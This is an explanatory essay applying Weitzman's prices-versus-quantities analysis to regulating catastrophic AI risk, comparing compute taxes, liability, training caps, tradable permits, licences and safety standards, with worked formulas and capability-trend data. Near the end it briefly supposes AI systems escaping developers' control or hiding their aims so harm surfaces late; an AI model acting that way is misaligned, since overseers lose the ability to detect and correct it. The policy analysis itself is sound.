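# Taxes, liability or caps: prices versus quantities for regulating catastrophic risk from AI

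## What does it mean to control a danger by price or by quantity?

A government that wants less of a harmful activity can charge for each unit and let people decide how much to do, or it can fix the total and let the cost of staying within it vary. Economists call this choice "prices versus quantities", after the 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, in which Martin Weitzman asked which one a planner should choose when the cost of complying is uncertain. His answer has shaped arguments about pollution ever since, especially over whether to tax carbon dioxide or cap it. The same question now comes up for large dangers from artificial intelligence, such as a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its makers can no longer control.

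### A cost that falls on someone else

Both methods address an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a stronger AI model. To use invented numbers, training costs $2 billion, the company expects to earn $3 billion from the result, and the model adds a 1-in-5,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is then $2 billion, so training the model would earn the company an expected profit of $1 billion but leave the world as a whole, including the company, $1 billion worse off in expectation. The company's owners bear some of the risk, but their share of it is tiny next to their share of the profit, so they go ahead even if none of them is malicious or careless.

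A century ago, in *The Economics of Welfare*, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described this gap as a divergence between "private" and "social" net product. In his examples, rabbits from land kept for game overrun the neighbour's fields, a factory in a residential quarter spoils the sites around it, and motor cars wear out roads that other people pay for. The injured parties have no practical way to charge for the damage, so Pigou proposed that the state intervene, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". He pointed to the special taxes on alcoholic drinks and to the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads.

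Pigou also listed activities that benefit people who don't pay for them, and he thought scientific research was the most important of these. An AI company probably belongs on both lists, since other people use its discoveries for free and also bear part of its risk. A charge that reflected only the risk would be too high.

### Pigou's taxes and Dales's rights

A price instrument fixes what an activity costs and lets the amount of it vary. The textbook example is a Pigouvian tax, a charge on each unit equal to the harm done by one more unit. A quantity instrument instead fixes how much of the activity is allowed and lets its cost vary. The simplest is a cap, though economists prefer to divide the cap into tradable permits, each giving its holder the right to one unit.

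The idea of tradable permits came from the study of water and air pollution. In *Pollution, Property and Prices*, John Dales (1968) proposed "markets in pollution rights". A control board would create a certain number of Rights, each allowing the holder to discharge one ton of waste, and polluters would buy and sell them. If the board issued fewer Rights than polluters wanted, the Rights would acquire a price. Dales thought this gave more certainty about water quality than a charge could, because a regulator using a charge would have to find the rate that produced the quality it wanted by trial and error.

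Thomas Crocker published a similar scheme two years before Dales (Banzhaf 2020, *A History of Pricing Pollution*). The harm from a chimney's smoke depends on who lives downwind, so Crocker wanted polluters to trade at ratios that matched their effect on each place, whereas Dales would have let them trade ton for ton.

Banzhaf also points out that the economists who first worked out detailed charges for pollution, chief among them Allen Kneese, hardly mentioned Pigou, though the idea is usually traced to him. The phrase "Pigouvian tax" spread only from about 1970. Pigou himself supported a form of cap as well as taxes: he thought every town needed an authority with power to limit the quantity of building in a given area.

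Governments have since used both instruments widely. Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland brought in carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992. The European Union's permit system came to cover more than 11,000 emitters, according to legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu's *Prices versus quantities*.

### One graph, two routes to the same point

The horizontal axis of a simple graph shows how much computing one company devotes each year to building stronger models, in arbitrary units, and the vertical axis shows dollars per unit. A downward-sloping line shows the marginal private benefit, what one more unit is worth to the company after paying for it. This starts close to $100 million, falls by $1 million with each further unit, and reaches zero by the hundredth. An upward-sloping line shows the marginal damage, the extra expected harm from one more unit, which starts at $20 million and rises by $1 million with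 each unit.

Without regulation, the company goes on to 100 units. The lines cross at 40 units, where one more unit brings the company $60 million and costs everyone else the same amount. Each unit before that brings the company more than it costs everyone else, and each unit after it brings the company less, so 40 is the best amount.

A regulator who can see both lines can reach the point where they cross in two ways. It can charge $60 million a unit, and the company will use every unit worth more than that and stop at 40. Or it can cap the company at 40 units. The company would then pay up to $60 million for permission to use one more, so a permit would sell for that much. Both methods lead to the same quantity and the same price at the margin. Hsu shows the pollution version of this graph in two panels, one for carbon taxes and one for emissions trading, and the curves cross at the same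 price and quantity in both. Weitzman called the relation a "formal identity" and concluded that any advantage of one instrument over the other must come from ignorance.

The result holds only if the lines have the usual shape. If each further unit of computing were worth *more* to the company than the one before, a tax could move the company from training at full scale to not training at all, and no rate would make it stop halfway. Weitzman noted this exception, which is relevant to the AI industry because scale has brought such large returns.

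Now suppose each unit is worth $20 million more to the company than the regulator thought, so the best amount is 50 units. Under the $60 million tax, the company goes on to 60 units, which is ten too many. Under the cap, it stays at 40, which is ten too few, and the price of a permit rises to $80 million. The two mistakes cost the same here because the two lines are equally steep. When the slopes differ, one mistake costs more than the other, and Weitzman worked out which one it is in each case.

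Real markets show the same split. During the financial crisis, carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6.6 per cent in the United States and 7.2 per cent in the European Union. In a permit scheme for power stations in the north-eastern United States, the cap stayed fixed while the auction price fell by 30 per cent between June and September 2009. Hsu counts this against caps, since a tax would have kept rewarding companies for further cuts, but adds that a boom reverses the argument, because a cap then constrains companies more and permits become expensive.

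Weitzman wrote that economists tend to favour prices and everyone else tends to favour direct limits, and he thought neither group had good grounds for a general preference. He pointed out that private companies almost never use internal prices to run their own departments, although they are free to do so.

### Fixing how instead of how much

The discussion so far has taken the danger of each unit as given, but AI developers partly choose it. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and has an interest in the matter, but the point is hard to dispute. Whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer built and how it tested them. The chance that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully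 the developer trained it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

A third route is the performance standard, which requires a stated level of safety, or stated safeguards, whatever the amount of activity. Weitzman made the practical case for it in a footnote about open-pit mines. Nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground around a mine, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the equipment that prevents it. Where a regulator can run a pass-or-fail test but can't measure the harm, a standard has a practical advantage over a price.

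### The units of AI

To tax or cap AI, a regulator needs something to measure, and most proposals use compute, the computing work that goes into building or running AI. People measure compute in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that limits on training are stated in powers of ten. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, for example, would allow a billion billion billion operations in a training run.

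Developers build a model by training it, which means adjusting it repeatedly using large amounts of data. Once the model is in use, companies usually measure its work in tokens, the words and pieces of words it takes in and puts out.

R&D compute is the computing power a company uses to improve its models rather than to serve customers. It includes failed experiments and the generation of training data, as well as the final training runs that produce a product. Those final runs are the visible part, but they may be only about 10 per cent of the total, according to felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, which relies mostly on an estimate for one laboratory in one year. If that figure is roughly right, a rule that covered only final runs would miss most R&D compute.

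A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that builds AI at or near the highest capability yet reached. Because there are few such companies, they are easier to watch than eleven thousand emitters, but a market in permits among them would have few traders.

### Sorting the proposals

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The bills cover everything from faked videos to rogue systems and apply to everyone from chip makers to users. Most proposals for controlling catastrophic risk draw on a much shorter list of instruments.

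| Proposal | Kind | What it fixes | What it leaves to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Price | The charge on each token | How much people use AI |
| Compute tax | Price | The charge on each FLOP or chip-hour | How much compute companies use |
| Liability | Price, paid after harm | Who pays for the damage | The size of the bill, the amount of activity and the precautions |
| Training cap | Quantity | The largest training run allowed | What developers give up by staying under it, and how many smaller runs they do |
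| Cap on R&D compute | Quantity | A company's total for the year | What the forgone research was worth |
| Tradable compute permits | Quantity | The total across all holders | The permit price, and who does the computing |
| Licences, limited in number | Quantity | How many developers may operate | What a licence is worth, and how much each holder builds |
| Licences for all who qualify | Performance standard | The conditions of entry | How many developers there are, and what qualifying costs |
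| Safety requirements | Performance standard | The tests or safeguards | The cost of compliance and the amount of activity |

Licences appear twice because the word covers two different things. Anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence, with no limit on the total number. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi permits is imposing a cap, even if it also sets standards for drivers. An AI licence would work in the first way if every developer that met the safety conditions received one, and in the second if the regulator issued only five. The two can overlap. felipecalerof observes that a licence with strict enough safety conditions could act as a hard cap on training compute, since nobody would qualify to go beyond a certain scale, and also notes that liability could act like a tax.

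Of the instruments in the table, permits borrow most directly from Dales, but they fit AI imperfectly. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, whereas felipecalerof argues that a FLOP spent at the frontier is more dangerous than one spent in a start-up. Crocker faced the same problem with smoke, whose harm depended on its source. His trading ratios would be the natural fix, but a regulator would need to know how much more dangerous frontier work is, and there is no equivalent of a wind map for estimating that.

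The AI taxes now under discussion in Washington mostly have purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists levies on chips, tokens, revenue and data centres, with aims that include raising money, discouraging layoffs and making data centres pay for the burden they put on their neighbours. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) describes some progressives' proposals, including an excise on the energy that data centres use, as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a token tax that would pay for housing, infrastructure and care work as automation spreads. Any of these taxes would make some AI activity more expensive and so might reduce risk a little, but their sponsors didn't choose the rates with a catastrophe in mind.

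Proposals that do have one in mind are mostly in the last row of the table. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The following month Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name refers to oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, remarks on how quickly it went from draft to bill. These proposals also face the counting problem, because a law has to say which developers and models it covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and American states still disagree on such definitions.

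A tax and a cap lead to different results only when the regulator is uncertain, so the choice between them for AI depends on what the regulator is uncertain about and how bad a mistake would be. One consideration is how fast expected harm rises as developers push further, compared with how fast the value of pushing further falls. Others are whether models that prove more useful than expected also tend to prove more dangerous, and whether the danger ends when the activity stops or accumulates over time. The choice also depends on whether anyone can measure what causes the harm, whether a company that caused a disaster could pay for the damage, and whether developers in other countries would face the same rule.

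## What did Weitzman prove?

Weitzman proved that a cap does better on average than a tax if marginal damage rises faster than marginal private benefit falls, and that a tax does better if it rises more slowly. Most of the later argument concerns the proof's assumptions, some of which fit a catastrophe badly.

### The regulator moves first

In Weitzman's model, the regulator announces either a price or a quantity while it is still unsure what the activity is worth to the firm. The firm then learns the value and does whatever is most profitable under the rule. The outcome stands until the regulator next revises the rule.

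Weitzman saw this uncertainty mainly as a gap in information. Even the engineers closest to production can't tell beforehand which way of working will be cheapest, and have to find out by trying. Similarly, researchers at an AI laboratory don't know what another batch of experiments is worth until they have run it.

If a regulator could adjust its rule continually and firms responded at once, it wouldn't matter which instrument it used. Weitzman (1978), in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, gave two reasons why regulation doesn't work like that. A firm that expects the rule to change soon won't take it very seriously, and true costs emerge only after firms have made investments that they can't easily undo. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, considered a rule that stays in force for five to ten years. A regulator of AI would probably want to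 revise a compute cap more often than that, which would make the choice of instrument matter less. But the data centres that firms build in response would outlast several revisions.

The ideal rule would tell the firm what to do in every possible situation. Weitzman ruled it out because such a contract would be expensive to write and hard to understand, and often only the firm would know which situation had arisen. He therefore assumed that the regulator would announce a single price or a single quantity, and asked which would come closer to the ideal rule. He rejected the common argument that prices require less information, because a regulator needs to know as much about costs and benefits to set the best price as to set the best quantity.

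### Deriving the formula

Let q be the number of units of compute a company uses. The regulator expects the two lines to cross at the quantity q\*, where both have the height p\*. Near that point the lines are:

marginal private benefit = p\* + θ − b(q − q\*)

marginal damage = p\* + η + d(q − q\*)

The slopes b and d are positive numbers that the regulator knows. The shock θ is how much more a unit of compute is worth to the company than the regulator expected, and the shock η is how much more damage that unit does than the regulator expected. The two shocks are independent, and each averages zero. The variance of θ, the average of its square, is σ².

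1. *The cap.* Since the shocks average zero, the best cap is q\*. The company uses all of it, unless θ is so low that it would have stopped sooner anyway.

2. *The tax.* The company goes on until one more unit is worth no more than the tax. The best rate is p\*, and setting p\* + θ − b(q − q\*) equal to p\* gives q = q\* + θ/b. Under the tax, then, the company departs from q\* by x = θ/b units.

3. *The difference.* Those x units bring the company p\*x + θx − bx²/2 and cause damage of p\*x + ηx + dx²/2. The tax payment doesn't count, because the government gains what the company loses. Subtracting damage from benefit leaves θx − ηx − (b + d)x²/2.

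4. *Substitution.* Replacing x with θ/b turns this into θ²(b − d)/(2b²) − θη/b.

5. *The average.* On average θ² equals σ², and θη equals zero because the two shocks are independent. What remains is the comparative advantage of prices, the expected welfare under the best price minus the expected welfare under the best quantity:

**Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²)**

Weitzman's own version, equation (20) in the 1974 paper, looks different because he wrote about goods instead of harms. In his notation the firm produces something desirable, such as clean air, at a cost C and with a benefit B, and the result is

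Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

where the double primes stand for the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal cost. To produce a unit of clean air, a polluter gives up a unit of pollution, and the cost is whatever that unit would have earned. So C″ is the same as b. B″ is negative, since each further improvement in the air is worth less than the last, and −B″ is the same as d. With those replacements the two formulas are identical. (Readers who go on to the 2018 paper should note that b there stands for the slope of the public benefit, which is d here.)

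### Two cases

Suppose slopes are in millions of dollars per unit, b is 1, and θ is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so σ² is 4. The table shows what happens when θ is +2. When θ is −2, the changes in compute change sign and the losses stay the same.

| | Steep damage, d = 3 | Gentle damage, d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best change in compute | +0.5 units | +1.6 units |
| Change under the tax | +2 units | +2 units |
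| Change under the cap | none | none |
| Loss under the tax | $4.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss under the cap | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |
| Δ | −4 | +1.5 |

The company responds to the tax the same way in both cases, because it considers only its own benefit and the tax rate. With steep damage, it should hardly have expanded, so the tax lets it expand far too much. With gentle damage, it should have expanded almost as much as it did, so the cap prevents a worthwhile expansion. The loss under the tax is always (d/b)² times the loss under the cap, so it is nine times as large in the first case and a sixteenth as large in the second.

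A larger σ² increases the loss from choosing the wrong instrument but doesn't change which one is wrong. The height of the damage line doesn't affect Δ. A more dangerous activity calls for a higher tax or a lower cap, but the choice between the two depends only on the slopes. If every unit of compute added the same small chance of the same disaster, the expected damage per unit would be constant and d would be zero. A tax would then do better however large the disaster was, unless the best amount of compute was none.

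### Why uncertainty about the damage drops out

People disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In Weitzman's model, that uncertainty is not by itself a reason to prefer a cap to a price, because a regulator who can't estimate the harm wouldn't know where to set the cap either.

Adar and Griffin (1976) reached the same formula for pollution in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* and explained the point with a graph. When pollution turns out to be more harmful than expected, a firm under a fixed tax doesn't respond, because its bill is the same, and neither does a firm under a cap. In the earlier example, suppose each unit of compute turns out to do $20 million more harm than the regulator thought. The best amount falls from 40 units to 30, but the company uses 40 under either policy, so the loss is $100 million in both cases.

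When the private benefit is also uncertain, the company's use of compute varies under the tax. It rises as often when the damage is unusually low as when it is unusually high, so the effects cancel. They no longer cancel if models that turn out to be more useful also tend to be more dangerous, and Weitzman gave a correction for that case in a footnote.

The result also holds if the regulator is unsure of the slope of the damage line, as long as it uses the average slope and that uncertainty is independent of the private shock. Uncertainty about the firm's slope, and so about how strongly the firm will respond to a tax, does change the result. Weitzman showed in another footnote that Δ then becomes σ²[b − d(1 + δ²)]/(2b²), where δ² measures the spread of possible responses around their average. With σ² = 4, b = 1 and d = 0.75, Δ is 0.5 when the response is certain, which favors a tax. If δ²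 is 0.5, Δ falls to −0.25, which favors a cap. A government taxing compute for the first time would have little experience of how far developers cut back, so this correction could be large.

### Kinks, emergencies and disastrous choices

Weitzman thought quantities were clearly better where benefits are "almost kinked", meaning a small change in the amount makes a sudden difference. His examples were the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. In the notation used here, d is very large around such a point. An AI capability that suddenly made a weapon feasible for many more people would be another example, if capabilities do arrive that abruptly.

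He said much the same about emergencies, in which he wrote that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices. If a rescue operation needs a certain number of aircraft, ordering airlines and the military to supply them would be inefficient, because some could spare a plane far more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would draw in the cheapest planes, but nobody could be sure how many would come, and too few would be disastrous.

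Shortages inside a production system can have a similar effect. If a factory runs short of a specialised ball bearing, the machines and materials that depend on it stand idle, costing far more than the bearings are worth. A surplus just goes into storage. Weitzman thought this explained why large organisations plan such supplies by quantity, but he didn't extend the argument to food crops, which go more or less straight to consumers.

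A tax can go badly wrong if damage rises steeply, or if the firm's benefit from each extra unit of activity hardly falls as it does more. In the second case, a small error in the tax rate causes a huge change in activity. If b, the rate at which that benefit falls, is 0.1 instead of 1, a shock of 2 moves the firm by 20 units instead of 2. This may be a problem at the AI frontier, where the value of extra compute could fall quite slowly.

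Because of these two dangers, Weitzman remarked that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". In his formula, Δ falls without limit as b approaches zero or as d grows without limit. But for any given d, the largest possible advantage of a tax is σ²/(8d), which it reaches when b is twice d. With σ² = 4 and d = 3, a tax can never be better than a cap by more than about 0.17, but it is worse by 4 when b is 1 and by 20 when b is 0.5. A tax can have a very large advantage only when both lines are nearly flat and the damage line is the flatter of the two.

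Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015), in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, found some support for this remark in a model with curved lines and shocks that multiply costs instead of adding to them. The spread of the shocks affected the expected result of setting a price but not of setting a quantity. They suggest that a price could do more harm than good if the shocks varied very widely.

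At the opposite extreme, when the private benefit is very steep, the choice between a price and a quantity matters little. Weitzman's example is a plant with fixed capacity, whose output hardly changes under either rule. A developer that can't get more chips is in a similar position if the best amount of compute is close to what it already has.

### Several firms

A price has a further advantage when the regulator faces several firms rather than one, because firms that can cut back cheaply will cut back more than the others. A regulator that gives each firm a fixed quota can't allow for cost differences it doesn't know about.

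Weitzman worked out this advantage for n firms with similar costs, where ρ is the correlation between the shocks to any two of them. A value of 1 means that the shocks always move together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. His equation (28), put into the notation used here, becomes

Δ = σ²(b − dk)/(2b²), where k = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The slopes b and d now describe the industry as a whole, and σ² is the variance of each firm's shock. If the shocks move together, k is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. If they are unrelated, k is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. In that case, some firms do more than expected under a tax while others do less, so the total stays fairly steady and steep damage matters less.

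In the earlier steep case, with σ² = 4, b = 1 and d = 3, the tax's advantage over the cap is −4 with a single firm. With five firms whose shocks are uncorrelated, it is +0.8, so the tax is better. If the five firms' shocks have a correlation of 0.9, it is −3.5, close to the result for one firm. With five firms, the tax is better only if the correlation is below one sixth.

Weitzman expected the correlation to be close to 1 when firms are much alike and use similar technology. Frontier developers probably fit this description, since they train similar kinds of model on similar kinds of chip. If extra compute turns out to be more valuable than expected for one of them, the same is likely to be true for the rest. A secret discovery at one company would weaken the correlation, but its rivals would have a strong incentive to look for the same thing. A tax on frontier compute would therefore gain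 much less from this effect than a tax on thousands of power stations and factories, whose costs differ for many local reasons.

The gain also depends on comparing the tax with fixed quotas. Weitzman pointed out that Dales's market in pollution rights would be better than quotas. Trading makes the industry behave roughly like a single firm, so the original comparison of slopes applies again. In the example of five firms with unrelated shocks, tradable permits would beat the tax by 0.8, the same amount by which fixed quotas lost to it. This assumes that the permit market works well, which is doubtful with five traders.

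Trading can also do harm. Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, found that fixed quotas may do better than tradable ones when the activities being traded aren't perfect substitutes, even if the regulator sets trading ratios that reflect the expected difference between them. For example, compute used by a careful developer would not be a perfect substitute for compute used by a reckless one.

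### The assumptions

Weitzman deliberately left out politics, law, monitoring and enforcement, though he thought they mattered. He described Δ as a benchmark against which a government could weigh them. For instance, he thought that if a legislature sets quantities while an agency sets prices, the prices might be more flexible but the agency might be more likely to give in to special interests.

The model also assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Schlee shows in *Quasilinearity and Its Discontents* that aversion to risk can favour prices, even with Weitzman's straight lines. So people's dislike of gambling with catastrophe isn't by itself an argument for a cap.

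The restriction to a single number has drawn more criticism. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that the case for quantities holds only if the state must charge the same rate on every unit. If the rate can rise with the amount, the state can make each firm's bill equal to the harm, so the firm will weigh the harm correctly whatever its own costs turn out to be. In the steep case above, a company facing such a schedule would expand by exactly 0.5 units. The objection is strong when there is one firm. With several, the harm from one firm's compute depends on what the others do, and Weitzman argued in 1978 that firms may not accept a bill that depends on things outside their control. He proposed combining a price with a penalty for straying from a target. A pure tax and a pure cap are the two extremes of this scheme.

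In *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, Kang (2026) lets the regulator use any payment schedule and still finds that setting a quantity is best. Kang's regulator knows the average benefit of cutting back but not how that benefit relates to the cost, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In the worst case, all the benefit falls in the situations where firms cut back least, so only the guaranteed minimum cutback has any value. The result holds even though Kang assumes constant marginal benefit, which would favour a tax in Weitzman's model. It applies only to a regulator who cares about the worst case and ignores how likely it is. Some people would want that attitude towards AI catastrophe, but it can lead to very expensive precautions.

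*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that, for AI, a tax falls short because developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. It proposes a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and after a trial it decides whether to allow the release. The trial lets the regulator learn before it commits itself, which the regulator in Weitzman's model can't do.

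Weitzman's derivation relies on an approximation that is least reliable when a catastrophe is possible. He treated both lines as straight near the expected best point, on the assumption that the uncertainty was small enough to keep the firm close to it. Malcomson (1978), in *Prices vs. Quantities: A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, questioned this step, and Weitzman replied in the same issue of the journal. Adar and Griffin found that if shocks multiply the firm's costs, the choice depends on the whole distribution of the shocks. *Environmental Instrument Choice in a Nonlinear World* reports that small changes in the variance can greatly affect which instrument is best. With AI, the uncertainty is large and the damage could rise sharply just beyond the expected best point. The regulator could then not learn much about the harm beyond that point by measuring the slope there.

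Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, used a simulation of the climate and the world economy to test how a sharp rise in damage affects the comparison between taxes and caps. In earlier runs, where damage rose gently, the best tax was worth nearly $350 billion and the best cap only $70 billion. Pizer then made damage rise sharply beyond three degrees of warming. In one version, the loss of world output went from 1.3 per cent at three degrees to 45 per cent at six. Caps did better in these runs, but the best cap never improved on the best tax by more than 10 per cent, though that could still be hundreds of billions of dollars.

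One reason is that either policy, if strict enough, avoids most of the catastrophe, and this matters far more than avoiding it efficiently. Another is that a cap on emissions doesn't fix the temperature, because nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond. A compute cap has the same weakness, since algorithmic progress lets developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute.

Pizer's result may still understate the difference for AI. In Weitzman's approximation, going ten units too far is exactly as bad as stopping ten units short, and his 2018 model starts again with better information at the end of each regulatory period. A government that has held AI back too much can loosen the rule in the next period, but it may not get another chance if developers have lost control of a system. This is a reason for a stricter rule under either instrument, and it strengthens the case for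 a cap if the cap can keep developers below the point of danger.

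## How steeply does harm rise near dangerous AI capabilities?

People who want to cap AI development often think a system can do only limited damage until it reaches some threshold of capability. Past that point, they believe, it could escape its developers' control, give someone the help needed to kill millions of people, or take over AI research and speed up its own improvement. If harm jumps like that, marginal damage rises very steeply at the threshold and going even slightly past it is ruinous, so Weitzman's comparison favours a cap.

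### A threshold in a known place

Newell and Pizer (2000) argue in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that steeply rising damage implies "a dangerous threshold that should be avoided at all costs", which a quantity control enforces efficiently. felipecalerof applies this to AI. Misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend) and catastrophic misuse either cause a catastrophe or don't, so they suit hard caps. Unemployment and other social harms probably grow more smoothly with the amount of AI in use, so they suit taxes. Caps are also easier to set when the goal is a fixed limit. A regulator that wants no training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP can simply forbid them, whereas with a tax it would have to guess what rate would keep every developer below that limit.

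The graph from the first section shows how a guess like that can go wrong. Suppose everyone knows that using more than 40 units of compute causes disaster and that using 40 or fewer is safe. At 40 units, one more unit is worth either $58 million or $62 million to the company, with equal probability, and that value falls by $1 million with each additional unit. A tax of $60 million per unit would lead the company to use 42 units half the time, causing disaster. A tax of $62 million per unit is safe, but when compute is less valuable, the company stops at 36 units and gives up four harmless units worth $240 million. The safe tax therefore wastes $120 million on average, while a cap at 40 units is just as safe and wastes nothing.

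Pizer found the same pattern in the climate simulations where damage rose sharply. Cutting emissions too little was so much worse than cutting them too much that the best tax was high enough to cut them too far in most cases.

### A threshold in an unknown place

Nobody knows where the dangerous level of AI capability is. Let L be the loss if the company crosses the threshold, and let F(q) be the chance that the threshold lies at or below q units. The density f(q) is the rate at which that chance grows, so it is roughly the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit. Then:

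expected damage = L·F(q)

expected marginal damage = L·f(q)

slope of expected marginal damage, d = L·f′(q)

where f′ is the slope of the density. A sudden loss has become a curve, and how steep the curve is depends on how precisely the regulator can place the threshold.

For a normal density (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, the slope is greatest one standard deviation below the mean, where it equals 0.242·L/s². The table uses a loss L of 1,000, or $1 billion in the graph's units.

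| Standard deviation | Greatest marginal damage | Greatest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399 | 242 |
| 2 | 199 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.6 |

Five times as much uncertainty makes the marginal damage curve 25 times flatter. In the graph, the company's marginal benefit falls with a slope of 1, so a cap can still do better than a tax when the standard deviation is 10. Above a standard deviation of about 16, marginal damage never rises steeply enough to favour a cap.

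Pizer noticed this effect in the climate debate and called it smearing. If the threshold for catastrophic warming could lie anywhere between minus three and plus nine degrees, expected damage looks much like the gentle curve that favours a tax. Pizer left this uncertainty out of the main simulations. That omission favoured caps, but they still did better than taxes only when damage was so steep that six degrees of warming would destroy nearly half of world output.

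A loss of $1 billion is tiny for a catastrophe. At any given amount of compute, a larger loss makes the slope steeper in proportion, but a sensible regulator would respond by tightening the rule until the threshold was unlikely to be near. At the best amount, q\*, expected marginal damage L·f(q\*) equals the marginal private benefit p\*. For a normal density with mean μ, the slope there is

d = p\*(μ − q\*)/s²

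The size of the loss now affects the slope, d, only through how far below the mean the regulator stays. If the best amount is 40 units, the marginal benefit is $60 million and the standard deviation is 5, then with a loss of $10 billion the regulator stays 2.3 standard deviations below the mean and d is 27. With a loss of $10 trillion, a thousand times larger, the regulator stays 4.4 standard deviations below the mean and d is 52, slightly less than double.

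In this example, the case for a cap reverses only if the regulator is very uncertain about where the danger lies. With a loss of $10 trillion, d falls below 1 only when the standard deviation reaches about 200 units, twice what the company would use without regulation. A regulator might be that uncertain about AI, since limits on training come in powers of ten and the regulator might be unable to place the danger more exactly than that. But 40 units is then the best amount only if the mean is about 700 units away. If the mean were much closer, the best amount would be zero, and the regulator would want a ban.

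All of this assumes that the regulator can describe its ignorance with a single bell curve. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that climate science doesn't support any single probability distribution for the costs of cutting emissions. Hill keeps every distribution consistent with the science and judges each policy by its highest expected cost among them. By this standard, the best permit scheme beats the best tax if little is known about how steeply firms' costs rise. If the science provides only limits and no probabilities, permits are never worse than taxes.

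Hill's result comes from uncertainty about how firms would respond to a tax, and it would hold even if everyone knew where the threshold was. Like Kang's result, though, it assumes a regulator that guards against the worst case.

### Beyond the likeliest point

The density falls once q passes the mean, so d turns negative. By then the company has probably crossed the threshold, and another unit adds little to expected harm. Economists call this kind of damage non-convex, and marginal damage can then be a poor guide to the right tax.

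Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, the mean is 40 units and the standard deviation is 5. Marginal damage and marginal benefit are both $71 million at 29 units, which is the best amount. They are equal again at about 52 units, at $48 million, but that is the worst amount, because the company has almost certainly caused the disaster by then and still has more than $1 billion of profit left to earn. Now suppose a regulator keeps adjusting the tax to match marginal damage at the company's current level. If the company is at 60 units, marginal damage is less than $1 million, so the regulator will cut the tax to almost nothing and the company will increase to 100 units.

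A regulator that worked out the whole curve could still set the tax at $71 million and hold the company at 29 units, but only if each further unit is worth less to the company than the one before. Otherwise the exception Weitzman noted applies, and a cap may be the only way to hold the company there.

The hump in marginal damage also depends on the assumption that the regulator learns nothing as developers advance. If crossing the threshold caused harm immediately, a company that had reached 52 units safely would have shown that the threshold was higher. In the same example, the chance of crossing it with the next unit, given that nothing has happened so far, keeps rising, from about 1 per cent at 29 units to 16 per cent at 40 and 43 per cent at 52. A regulator that revised its rule as developers advanced would therefore find each further unit more dangerous than the last. If the harm took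 years to appear, as it might with a system that hid its aims, reaching 52 units without visible harm would be much weaker evidence that the threshold had not been crossed.

felipecalerof wants to limit how fast capabilities grow for a related reason, so that tests can catch a dangerous one as it emerges. That plan needs capabilities to arrive slowly enough for someone to notice.

### Have capabilities arrived suddenly?

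One broad measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before. That month, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new trend line also starts almost five points above where the old one stood in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

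Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and checking its predictions against later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a sudden jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models intensively. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. The 2024 jump was therefore real, but it was nine months long and may have been narrower than the index suggests.

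Another common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes successfully half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation group METR, covers models released since 2019 and finds that time horizons have grown exponentially, with no sign of a slowdown.

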